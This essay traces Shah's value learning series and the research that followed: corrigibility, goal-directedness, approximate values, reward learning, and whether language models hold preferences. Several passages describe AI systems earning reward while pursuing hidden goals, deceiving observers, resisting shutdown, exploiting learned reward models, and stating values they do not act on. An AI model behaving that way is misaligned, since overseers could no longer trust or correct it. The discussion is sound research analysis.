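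Trying to avoid such trade-offs by ranking the norms in strict order is precarious in complex environments, according to Neufeld (2026), because an agent there often can't avoid some risk of breaking an important norm. A delivery robot that ranks "never injure anyone" above everything else would accept any delay, and break any lesser rule, to make an accident very slightly less likely. Neufeld instead proposes letting users choose among approximately ideal policies, which returns the decision about how to balance the norms to humans.

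Norms also vary from place to place and over time. Shah agreed with a commenter that an AI would first need some idea of where one group ends and another begins. Change over time is the harder problem for his proposal, because he thought loopholes might be tolerable only if norms changed as fast as the world did. *Shaping New Norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2023) argues that AI is already developing much faster than societies usually form norms.

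## From 2019: objections to giving up on learning the whole of human values

In the conclusion to the series, posted on 3 February 2019, Shah returned to the argument he had been criticizing since November. According to this argument, a superintelligence that nobody can exploit must be an expected utility maximizer. Mathematics would then determine everything about it except its utility function, so the only way to make it safe would be to get that function right.

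Shah attacked the first step hardest. He claimed, "with almost the force of a theorem", that it tells us nothing useful about the AI people will build. His remaining doubt came almost entirely from knowing that other smart people disagreed. One of his examples was a calculator. If we model it as pursuing the goal of giving correct answers, we should expect it to show 8 for 5 + 3 even after someone has hit it with a hammer. A commenter raised a similar objection to the idea that nobody could exploit such an AI, arguing that calling an agent impossible to exploit assumes a particular goal. We can't beat the program AlphaZero at chess, but we could easily beat it if the real game were "don't get unplugged".

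Shah was milder about ambitious value learning itself. He thought it could still be rescued, though the ways to do so looked quite difficult, and he told readers to treat the essay's strong claims as his impressions rather than his beliefs. He recommended exploring corrigible AI, norm-following, limited services, and narrow value learners built into larger systems. He also repeated that any plan for good long-term outcomes needs continuing data about humans.

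### Whether people can be trusted to steer

In January, Wei Dai had asked whether Shah was more hopeful about such alternatives or equally pessimistic about everything. Dai was equally pessimistic, because he thought goal-directed agents had three advantages that other designs may struggle to match.

One objection is that researchers already have theory about goal-directed agents, which may one day let them reason rigorously about safety, while a theory of corrigibility would have to start from scratch and might not be possible. Shah answered that there probably wasn't time for a formal solution and that an adequate informal one would very likely be enough. Dai replied that theory also improves informal thinking, and that he found corrigible agents really confusing to think about. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest downside of trying to build AI without goals. Thornley's theorems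 and those in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* have since supplied some of the missing theory, though a proof about an ideal agent doesn't show that training will produce one.

Dai's second point was that goal-directed agents are economically efficient without extra work, whereas other designs have to achieve efficiency and safety together. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. If developers can be persuaded of the danger, a safer design doesn't need to be as efficient to compete. He still counted the efficiency argument as a significant point in Dai's favor.

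Shah and Dai argued longest about the weaknesses of the people in charge. People's values drift, others can corrupt or manipulate them, and they cooperate badly. Dai argued that designs that keep people in control also keep these weaknesses. Shah objected that an AI's goal has to come from people too. Dai suggested taking it from idealized humans, from a procedure for solving philosophical problems, or from an explicit list of values. Shah thought people could tell a corrigible AI to use the same procedure, and Dai accepted that. Shah also said that real people could choose to defer to idealized ones, but Dai answered that someone might corrupt the real people before that choice became feasible.

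Suppose an honest council controls a corrigible AI and plans to hand the largest decisions to idealized humans in 20 years, when the AI can work out what they would want. If a faction seizes the council in year five, the AI obeys the faction. Dai's alternative, an AI whose final goal is to defer to idealized humans, would ignore the faction. Shah agreed that this could solve the problem and that it wasn't clear whether an AI without goals could do anything similar. But Dai's AI would also ignore an honest council that discovered in year five that the engineers had defined "idealized" badly. The design therefore protects against bad overseers only if the engineers get the definition right at the start. Dai claimed only that the two approaches looked about equally unpromising.

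Dai extended the argument in December 2025 in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, or whether there are moral truths that hold whatever people want. An AI that reasons well should share this uncertainty, so it can't be sure that serving people is right. Dai fears that alignment training will suppress or distort such reasoning, or teach the AI to hide it. A corrigible AI that understood philosophy and strategy better than its overseers would often have to accept "correction" from people who were wrong about very important matters.

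A commenter proposed dividing the work, so that one system does philosophical research, another plans on people's behalf, and a third just follows instructions. That way, no single system has to be both wise and obedient. But people would still decide whether to accept the research, and Dai doesn't trust their judgment.

### Whether defense needs a long-term planner

Even if one laboratory takes Shah's advice, the others still have an incentive to build goal-directed AI. A commenter on the concluding essay considered this the much more pressing problem, and Vanessa Kosoy developed the point a year later in the LessWrong review. She argued that a powerful agent with the goals we want would protect us from agents with other goals. Without such an agent, we would need very sophisticated long-term plans to defend ourselves, perhaps including a drastic restructuring of the world, which she compared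 with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments for mass surveillance. She wrote that a system that can produce such plans is almost by definition goal-directed.

Shah repeated that an AI could find such plans without carrying them out. Kosoy expected systems that learn to plan by emulating people to lose to systems that plan from the start, which use computing power more efficiently and take more risks. This matters less if an AI must be able to emulate people accurately, for long periods and faster than real time, before it can gain a strategic advantage over everyone else. Safer systems based on such emulation could then finish the safety work in time. If much weaker AI can gain that advantage, the safer systems will arrive too late. Even in the favorable case, Kosoy thought they would probably lose to an unaligned agent that someone released before the defenses were ready.

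Neither of them offered evidence about which case is real. Their views were also more similar than they sound. The design Kosoy favored has no fixed preferences, and she accepted that an aligned AI would be only weakly goal-directed, because its user is only weakly goal-directed. She still wanted researchers to study strongly goal-directed agents, and compared trying to understand the weak kind first to studying molecules without understanding atoms.

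### Whether nearly right values are good enough

In a comment on his first essay, Shah acknowledged that an AI might fail to learn the true utility function and still do only slightly worse than the best possible. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, so an AI optimizing a slightly altered version of it would create a world we wouldn't value.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) worked out when a nearly right value function can lead to disaster. In their first model, researchers can guarantee that an AI's values differ from people's in at most a small share of the possible states of the world. The AI's power to optimize then grows without limit. Its value function counts as catastrophic if this growth leads to the worst outcome by human standards, whatever optimization method the AI uses.

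Their example is an AI that controls two switches at a railroad junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that makes two trains collide, 0. An AI that agrees about the first three but scores the collision at 1 is right about 75% of the settings and will cause the crash. With 20 switches, an AI could agree with people about all but one of the 1,048,576 settings and still choose the worst. Only complete agreement rules this out if people consider no setting perfect. If they do consider some perfect, the AI would have to misjudge all of those as well to cause a catastrophe, so with 100 perfect settings out of 1,000, it would have to be wrong about at least 101. The more settings people consider perfect, the more errors an AI can make without causing a catastrophe.

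Cross and colleagues prove that, in a continuous world, a catastrophic function exists however small the permitted error. The function copies people's values almost everywhere but adds a thin spike at the worst state. They call it "not particularly natural" and stress that they prove only that such functions exist, not how likely training is to produce one. To calculate that, they would need to know which functions training favors. A preference for simple functions is the obvious candidate, but the result then depends on the language used to measure simplicity, as it did when Armstrong and Mindermann applied Occam's razor.

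Another of their models covers a more ordinary mistake, in which the AI values the right things but weighs them differently than we do. Cross and colleagues credit the suggestion to study proxies that leave nothing out to Neth, whose *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) discusses when maximizing a proxy for what we want does harm. Suppose the café owner and her AI both care about how many meals are served and how much customers enjoy them, but weigh the two differently. Her budget will pay for 40 excellent lunches, 70 good ones or 120 that nobody enjoys. Each option is efficient, because the AI can't improve on one count without losing on the other. Cross and colleagues prove that any efficient compromise, including the 120 bad lunches, is the AI's favorite under some way of weighing the two. Values that are nearly right in this way are therefore safe only if the owner could live with every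 efficient compromise.

All these results assume unlimited optimization, so they support Shah's case against maximizers more than the claim that approximate values are useless. A quantilizer choosing at random from the best tenth of the 1,048,576 settings would pick the misjudged crash only about once in 105,000 tries. *Core Safety Values* also favors a limited target, but for a different reason. It recommends a small set of safety values instead of the whole of human morality, citing a proof that if the set of objectives grows too large, even approximate alignment becomes intractable for agents with unlimited computing power.

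Roger Dearnaley would keep the aim of learning the whole of human values but let the AI keep revising its answer. In his view, an AI doesn't need a complete description of human values, only a definition of what it is researching, like a mission statement. The forum's *Value Learning* page lists his proposal for such a definition, based on evolutionary psychology, under December 2025. An AI that treats its estimate as provisional has a reason not to optimize for it too hard, but it will improve the estimate only if the definition directs it to the right evidence.

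### Learning first how people want to decide

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only when the AI has no assumptions about how behavior relates to values, so one response is to supply some. Dai sketched a two-stage way to do this in the comments on Shah's first essay. The AI first learns how a person wants their life to go while they are still working out what they value. The person might ask for a safe and supportive place to think, conversations with other people, and the AI's help with philosophical problems, but no strong pressure toward any conclusion. The AI then works out which future lives would meet those wishes, and learns the full utility function only from those lives.

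A café owner, for example, hasn't decided whether she wants a larger profit or a place where her neighbors like to sit. She says she would like to decide after a month off and some long talks with her sister, with honest accounts in front of her. The AI simulates many such months and learns from what she wants at the end of them, rather than from how she runs the café now, when she is tired and behind on the rent.

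Shah pointed out that this is still ambitious value learning, with a mistake model built in by hand, in which anything people do may be a mistake except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most mistake models and could work, but people may also be wrong about how they want their lives to go. For example, they say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might do better if they let the AI argue with them about what they care about. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. He wanted autonomy only because he didn't know how to let an AI influence him safely. Shah replied that the AI might still infer something close enough to give us a great future.

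The proposal therefore works only if nearly right values are good enough. It also requires the simulated lives to agree. The owner might end six of ten simulated months wanting profit and the other four wanting company, depending on which argument her sister made first. Shah thought people's considered goals probably do depend on the arguments they happen to hear. Another commenter hoped that, without outside pressure, those goals would still cluster around what a person already finds most important.

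*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) assumes instead that a person's values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some values from other values as well as from behavior. If the AI knows that the owner closes early on Sundays to be with her children, it can guess that she would turn down a Sunday wedding, even if nobody has asked her to host one. This would help in new situations, but the AI will misread anyone whose values don't fit together in this way.

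### Whether feedback only moves the difficulty

Feedback and norms don't remove the need for a mistake model. Shah said so in the concluding essay and urged researchers to ask what each proposal assumes about the feedback it gets. Steven Byrnes raised this problem for assistance games, where the AI is supposed to have the goal that the human gets what she wants. He noted that it might have learned a substitute that differs from this goal in new situations. Shah called the criticism reasonable. He thought the AI was quite likely to map behavior to preferences inaccurately and so learn some other goal, perhaps a catastrophic one. Instruction-following has a similar problem. We want an AI to do what we mean, and one forum commenter argued that doing so perfectly may amount to having our values.

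But moving the difficulty can also make it smaller. An ambitious learner's model of human mistakes has to support every decision the AI makes, whereas a narrow learner's only has to be good enough for people to notice the AI's errors while they can still correct them. Companies can also train their overseers, as Shah had noted in January. None of this helps with errors that people don't notice, such as the wrong answers that raters in Wen and colleagues' study approved more often after the model was trained.

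Later writers named the two aims. *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* uses "value alignment" for building an independent AI whose values are close enough to ours, and "intent alignment" for building one that accepts correction or follows instructions. Some forum writers want to start with intent alignment and use it to reach value alignment, so that the whole future doesn't depend on how the first powerful AI interprets our wishes. This seems the most sensible way to combine them, but it needs overseers who stay trustworthy until the handover, and Dai worried that they might not.

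### Whether there are true values to find

Other critics think Shah didn't go far enough in giving up on learning human values. Sotala argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values and that the usual concept of preference is inadequate. Sotala proposes defining values as the mental representations in which the brain encodes how valuable things are, which would at least give an AI something to look for.

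Charlie Steiner, who wrote a series of essays on Goodhart's law and value learning, denies that there is one set of values to find. To infer what someone wants, an observer has to decide which physical system counts as the person, what to do when they contradict themselves, and how to extend their wishes to new situations. Different choices lead to different values, and even a complete record of the brain wouldn't settle which are right. In *Goodhart*, the last essay in the series, Steiner calls for value learning "without needing True Values at all."

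Steiner's main illustration is an AI that builds several models of a person and compares the values they imply. One model of the café owner might imply that she wants profit and another that she wants company, but both imply that the AI shouldn't burn the café down. Where the models disagree, the AI follows people's preferences about how it should interpret them. Steiner accepts that this is circular, since the AI needs a model of people to learn those preferences. The AI also avoids pushing the world into states so strange that modeling people as having preferences no longer makes sense. This approach makes the target larger, because the AI only has to end up within the range of values we could reasonably attribute to people.

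One objection is that no outcome can be bad if nobody really wants anything. Steiner's dialogue *Humans aren't agents* answers that our ordinary, changeable wants are enough to call an outcome bad. A better objection, from a commenter on the series, is that Steiner had shown only that good values are hard to infer, not that none exist. The commenter added that warnings about Goodhart's law already assume the best case, in which there are true values for the AI to approximate. If there are none, the danger remains and may get worse.

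Another commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI to invent new technology. An AI that stays where its models agree may then be unable to do much. Steiner doesn't claim to have a working design. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* compares planning a complete method now to designing a dam before learning how water and steel behave.

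Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, applies a similar argument to whole societies. People disagree about values and change them over time, sometimes because of AI, so there is no fixed set of values to align AI with. Some philosophers would align AI with principles chosen by a fair process, but Großmann replies that someone would still have to decide which process is fair. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI systems. Both views fit Shah's claim that AI needs continuing feedback. But Großmann also argues that individually aligned AI systems can still do harm together, for example by competing. The café owner can correct her own AI when it undercuts the bakery next door, but she can't stop a price war in which every shop's AI cuts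 prices because the others do.

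## From 2019: what later research programs took from the series

Most of the series' first readers came from the small community that had argued about it in the comments. A Cambridge reading group discussed it in February 2019. By May, Shah had also answered questions about it at an AI Safety Reading Group session, according to *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019), a notice from CHAI, his center at Berkeley.

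The second chapter has had the most lasting influence. Its essay on coherence arguments drew close attention when LessWrong reviewed its best posts of 2018. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* topic page lists the essay second, after a literature review that starts from Shah's work.

### Trying to define goal-directedness

Adam Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020) opened a sequence of posts on the subject. In January 2021, he followed it with a literature review written with Michele Campolo and Joe Collman. As far as the three knew, Shah's essays were the first public and widely read work to question whether AI must have goals. They also noted that Shah had relied on intuition instead of a definition, and argued that nobody can decide whether to work on less goal-directed AI without being able to identify such systems.

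They collected what other writers had assumed about goals and turned it into five tests for any proposed definition.

| Test | What a definition should imply |
|---|---|
| Goals | Only some utility functions count as goals |
| Explanation | The more goal-directed a system is, the better a goal predicts it, compared with a description of its mechanism |
| Generalization | It adapts more when its surroundings change |
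| Far-sightedness | It considers consequences further ahead |
| Competence | It pursues its goal more efficiently, but needs only minimal ability to reach it |

The first test comes directly from Shah's proof that every behavior maximizes some utility function. Shimi and colleagues found that his critics had disputed the proof's implications, but not the proof itself. The fourth test appears almost only in writing on AI safety. Psychologists will call a rat goal-directed even if it plans no further than the next lever, but an AI with such short-range plans would have little reason to gather power.

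Vanessa Kosoy's definition was one of the two that they found most promising. It says that a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, and D measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point, ζ₀. If the goal and the beliefs together take 1,000 bits to describe, and no program shorter than 1,500 bits performs as well, g is 500. For the utility function that Shah wrote to fit the twitching robot, g is close to zero, because describing that function takes about as many bits as describing the robot's behavior. This answers Shah's construction elegantly, but nobody can compute K in general.

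Shah was not convinced that the review was asking the right question. He told its authors that their account of explanation captured what people mean by goals but had little bearing on AI risk, the reason he wanted a definition. In his newsletter he added that he would choose whichever definition best supported the argument for AI risk. A commenter suggested that if no definition makes the argument work, the argument is wrong. Shimi replied that showing no such definition exists would be extremely hard, and that the everyday concept was a good place to start. Richard Ngo wanted a definition that predicts which kinds of training produce goal-directed systems, because nobody had an artificial general intelligence to observe and one might deceive its observers anyway.

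Shah's standard seems better for safety research, because a definition can match ordinary usage perfectly without helping an engineer predict which systems will resist being switched off. Shimi made the related point in an earlier discussion that Shah had never claimed AI without goals would be safe in every way. A self-driving car with no long-term goals can still run someone over because it mistakes them for part of the road.

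### From definitions to measurements

The papers that later tried to measure goal-directedness owe less to the series. Ngo mentored Xu and Rivera's project, and they cite the 2021 review. They compare how likely a policy is to arise from solving a randomly chosen reward function with how likely it is to arise from choosing actions at random. If a classifier assigns a 75% probability that a policy came from a reward function, the policy scores 0.75/0.25 = 3. In 10,000 small artificial worlds, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put. High-scoring policies tended to keep moving and to keep more states within reach, as Turner's work on power-seeking had predicted.

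Everitt and colleagues, including Shah, also cite the review, but as an example of work that fails to separate an agent's goal-directedness from its ability. Arghal and colleagues cite both papers and add tests in which a language model has to reach one goal on the way to another.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, cite neither the series nor the review. They start from Dennett's intentional stance and adapt a method that Brian Ziebart developed for inverse reinforcement learning. The earlier work they consider closest to their own is a paper by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which compared goal-based and mechanical explanations of behavior in May 2018, months before Shah's essays. For a single choice among n actions, their measure is

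max over β of E[log P(a | s, β)] − log(1/n)

P is the Boltzmann model of someone pursuing the goal. The formula measures how much better that model, with the best-fitting β, predicts the agent's behavior than a random guess does. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes toward it scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because β can be negative. A high score therefore shows that the cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants it.

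MacDermott and colleagues warn that any such measure must avoid the trivial result that every policy maximizes a utility function made to fit it. They do this by letting the utility depend on things other than the agent's own actions. Shah makes the same point, but they may well have reached it independently, since anyone who tries to infer a goal from behavior soon runs into the problem.

### Tasks without a reward function

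Shah's research moved toward getting AI to do particular tasks. In August 2019 he told AI Impacts that he was mostly trying to get AI researchers to think about what happens when their systems work with people. He said that for a while he hadn't seen any research that felt useful for solving alignment itself, though he was beginning to. In his 2020 talk, he used "value learning" for any method by which a system learns what it should do, including a robot learning to clean a room. He thought "specification learning" might be a better name.

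In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), he and his colleagues proposed a contest on this kind of problem. Entrants had to train agents for four tasks in Minecraft: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals in a village without disrupting it, and building a house to match the village. Each task came with a short description in English and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. Entrants could use any method. People then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the agent that did better.

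On the podcast TalkRL, Shah justified the BASALT contest with his argument from the third chapter that whoever writes a reward function has considered only a few of the situations it covers. Asking people about particular situations demands much less of them. In the newsletter that presented BASALT, Shah connected the contest with Russell's *Human Compatible*. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2017 work on inverse reward design for the idea that a reward function is only flawed evidence of what its designer wants.

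*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the second contest, which gave entrants a model that could already move around in Minecraft. The scores below come from the judges' choices. The organizers calculated them separately for each year, so scores in different columns can't be compared.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 37 | 63 |
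| Submissions | 271 | 504 |
| Winner's score | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Score of the organizers' imitation baseline | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Scores of two expert players | – | 2.17 and 2.43 |

Both winners relied heavily on hand engineering. The 2021 winner, KAIROS, trained a classifier on about 82,000 labeled images and wrote rules for what to do when it recognized a cave or a mountain. Obsidian, which used only imitation, came close behind with 0.61. The third-placed team also trained a reward model on comparisons between clips. The model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but training the agent with it brought no visible improvement, so the team left it out. The result is weak evidence about feedback from people, because the team ran short of time and generated the comparisons by simple rules, such as always preferring a human's clip to the agent's.

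In 2022 the teams KAIROS and KABasalt worked on learning from preferences. Both won research prizes but scored −0.36 and −0.38, no better than the baseline. The contests showed that researchers can set and judge tasks that nobody knows how to write a reward for. They gave much less support to the hope that human feedback would beat hand-built solutions, at least with the tools available then. Shah thought that was worth finding out, and told TalkRL that a benchmark should show how much engineering helps. *BEDD* (2023) turned the contest into a standing benchmark with a public dataset.

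By the time of the podcast, Shah had joined DeepMind. He was later the lead author of Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on its technical approach to AGI safety. To guard against an AI pursuing aims its developers never intended, the paper proposes two lines of defense. Developers first train the model under human oversight, with AI helping people judge work they couldn't judge alone. They then monitor the model and restrict its access, in case the training has failed. Neither step requires a complete account of human values, which fits Shah's 2019 conclusion. The first step is closer to Christiano's amplification and to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, than to anything Shah proposed in the series.

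### A return to inferring rewards

Joar Skalse returned to the problem Shah had turned away from. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, with companion posts from February 2025, aims at a mathematical theory of when a learned reward is good enough to maximize. Skalse first asks whether reward functions are the right way to state goals, then how close a learned goal must be to the intended one and how to measure that closeness. Comparing the reward values directly doesn't work, because multiplying every reward by a thousand doesn't change what the AI does. Skalse then asks which learning methods come close enough, how much wrong assumptions about people distort their results, and how to optimize safely when the error is known to be within some limit.

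Skalse thinks rewards will matter because other methods depend on what people already know how to do. An AI that imitates strong chess players might become slightly better than any of them by combining their best moves, but it needs something like reward maximization to invent new strategies and outclass them. Skalse therefore expects that people will eventually give an AI a reward function to optimize in a large, open-ended domain, which Shah had hoped to avoid.

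In the agenda, Skalse takes the difficulties described in the first chapter seriously, especially misspecification, and recommends Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. But Skalse never mentions the series, and gives other reasons for focusing on inverse reinforcement learning: it can use far more data than other methods, the problem is hard enough to force deeper progress, and some safety researchers base their plans on it, usually in the form of assistance games. Skalse estimated that a theory of this kind might take one to three years, and told a commenter that the work would either show how to specify goals through reward learning or explain precisely why that is impossible.

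### What was already under way

Much of the move toward limited goals and human feedback began before the series. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016, and Christiano and others published a method for training AI on human comparisons in 2017. Christiano's series on iterated amplification ran on the Alignment Forum alongside Shah's. In his 2020 talk, Shah said that people's feedback limits what an AI can learn from them, and named three ways around this, none of which came from his essays: iterated amplification, debate, and recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems.

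According to the forum commenter who quoted him, Shah himself thought that researchers weren't investigating the plan to infer all human values and maximize them. If so, the essays reported a change in the field more than they caused one. Most machine learning researchers had never planned to learn a complete utility function, and companies would almost certainly have trained assistants on human comparisons without the essays.

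The essays deserve more credit for changing how safety researchers argue. Shimi and colleagues took their subject from Shah, and at least two later papers cite their review. Citations don't reflect whatever people learned from conversations and comment threads, so the series' influence was probably somewhat larger. But it did not persuade everyone Shah hoped it would. Six months after the series ended, he told AI Impacts that, as he understood it, MIRI still expected any sufficiently powerful AI to look like an expected utility maximizer. He said he had written a post explaining why he disagreed, and he listed the question among his main disagreements with MIRI.

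## From 2022: whether large language models weaken the 2018 case

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users soon found that it usually did what they meant and could explain why someone might regret a decision, even though nobody had programmed it with a model of human error. According to the November 2018 essays, behavior alone can't separate what people want from what they do by mistake. But language models also learn from people's written explanations of what they did, their regrets and their criticism of one another, which might contain the information that behavior lacks.

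### What a sentence adds

The commuter's Monday detour may be a bad habit or a sign that she loves the river, and an observer can't tell which from her route alone, however many Mondays they watch. Then she writes to her sister that she took the river road on autopilot again and missed the start of a meeting. Suppose someone with a bad habit would send such a message on one Monday in ten, and someone who loves the river on one in a thousand. An observer who began with even odds should now be 99% sure that the detour is a habit.

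The message helps only because of those two figures, which are based on the assumption that people mostly mean what they write about their own lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the commuter's words, because writing is also behavior and Christiano's lookup table already contained everything she would ever write. For example, a commuter who wants to waste time and always describes her wishes in reverse would send the same message.

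But an engineer no longer has to supply the assumption. People often write that they were "on autopilot" as an excuse, and a model that learns to predict their writing learns what the excuse means.

A model that learns its assumptions from people also learns their mistakes. Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's essay, might write that he enjoys every cigarette. One forum commenter pointed out that children learn what they are supposed to say about values, which makes statements about values easier to fake than the motives behind them. A model that has also learned from thousands of ex-smokers can infer that Bob may be wrong about himself. It would do worse on a question that most people get wrong or that nobody has considered. Christiano warned that a perfect model of a person only gets us as far as mimicking that person. His warning therefore still applies, but to judgments instead of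 actions. This limit is less strict, because people can often recognize a better plan than any they would have made.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI had overestimated one part of the alignment problem. MIRI's writers had long warned about machines that follow a badly stated goal to the letter. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares illustrated this with the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

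Barnett divides the problem into specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about what the function favors. He thinks GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first part, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. A program could call a later model whenever it needed such a judgment. Understanding human values wouldn't be enough to solve the first part, since an AI could understand them and still lie or stay silent.

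He didn't argue that alignment is easy, and he considered the second part unsolved. He guessed that MIRI had expected machines to master language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late for that ability to help. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected GPT-4's command of language so early.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He argued that the hard step is getting a goal into the AI's preferences, and that complicated values make this harder because there is more to get right. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which could be part of the machine but don't solve its main problem. Barnett answered that his own essay had already granted the point about prediction.

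A commenter then restated Barnett's argument in a form Barnett accepted. In this version, if a few lines of code can query a language model about what is good, engineers only have to specify a short goal, however complicated human values are. A critic objected that an instruction to phone a random stranger and ask is just as short. Someone else found the comparison unfair because a model built into the AI could follow all of the AI's reasoning, unlike a stranger.

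Another participant doubted that a short description would help, since a better model of the world also shortens the descriptions of bad goals. Suppose human values once took 1,000 bits to describe and a harmful goal took 990, and a language model reduces these to 30 and 20. If training favors simple goals the way a simplicity prior does, the harmful goal is still 1,024 times as likely as human values. This is a good reason not to infer safety from a short description, but nobody has measured the two lengths.

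Bensinger explained the gap between knowing and caring by saying that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, but an AI that doesn't care about people may still be excellent at it. A commenter replied that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalize bad preferences just as heavily. Bensinger responded with the example of an AI whose developers want it to make diamonds. If the AI really wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that making diamonds will let it do so, it will earn full reward. The example shows that good behavior in training can't rule out a bad motive, but it doesn't show how often training produces one.

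In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagined a machine that simulates the physics of the universe from every possible starting point, keeps the simulations that fit its data, and uses them to predict text. It would answer moral questions at least as well as GPT-4, but an engineer who looked inside would find only particles, with no concept of human values to aim the machine at. Good answers therefore don't show that a system contains such a concept. However, a language model can't work like Wentworth's machine because it has far too little computing power. Carlsmith has also suggested that training on so much human writing gives an AI humanlike concepts that could shape its motives.

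Much of the exchange was about what MIRI had said years earlier. The rest mixed three claims: that a model can predict human judgments, that those judgments stay sound when a powerful system optimizes for them, and that the model itself acts in line with them. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the other two.

### Predicting what people judge

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion et al., 2023) reports a test in which GPT-3.5 rated the ethics of behavior in 464 short scenarios that people had already rated. The correlation between its ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

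An average hides disagreement, so this result doesn't show whether the model can predict one person's judgment. Familiar scenarios may also make the task too easy. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder et al., 2025) tested this by changing a few words in some scenarios so that the meaning changed. People's ratings changed much more than the models' did. The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models' ratings probably reflect such changes more often. Barnett's argument requires only roughly human accuracy, which language models seem to have on ordinary questions.

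### Judgments under optimization

The function in ambitious value learning must meet a higher standard, because a far more capable AI will search for whatever scores highest under it. Soares made this objection to Barnett, arguing that people's approval or disapproval in particular dilemmas doesn't capture what they would find worth pursuing after long reflection. If engineers have a superintelligence pursue a language model's account of what people would want, small flaws in the model's philosophical reasoning could cause large differences in the result.

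Nobody can test that on a superintelligence, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested a small version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the large model scored higher, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score for the answers rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

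When the system simply generated n answers and kept the one that the small model liked best, the gain according to the large model followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the system's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the small reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the system picks the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.75 for the best of 22,000 and to zero for the best of 24 million. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline.

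The large model was only a stand-in for people, and today's reward models are far better than any in the experiment. Still, the result fits Soares's objection and the older one in the series, that a system searching hard enough will find the errors in a learned function. The result is less worrying for modest uses. If the café owner had a language model check her ten plans for Friday evenings, its errors would matter only if they led it to overrate one of the ten.

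### Do models have preferences of their own?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asked whether language models have stable preferences. The researchers repeatedly gave a model two possible events, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives, and asked which it preferred. They asked in both orders and fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² to each event, so that

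P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for x is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. This formula fitted the more capable models better. Those models were also less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x. The largest models did so under 1% of the time.

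The fitted preferences included some that few developers would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it would probably have told a user who asked directly that all lives are equal. If the measurement is right, a model can state a common human judgment but make choices that follow a different one.

But the test forced the model to choose one of the options. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that much of this pattern disappeared when GPT-4o could answer that it was indifferent. They also found that models' answers to questions about values changed with formatting details that shouldn't matter. The increase in consistency is harder to dismiss than any particular exchange rate. It gives some support to Yudkowsky's expectation that capable systems look coherent, at least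 when they answer questionnaires. *Utility Engineering* mostly measured models' answers, rather than whether models act on such preferences.

### Rules that models know and break

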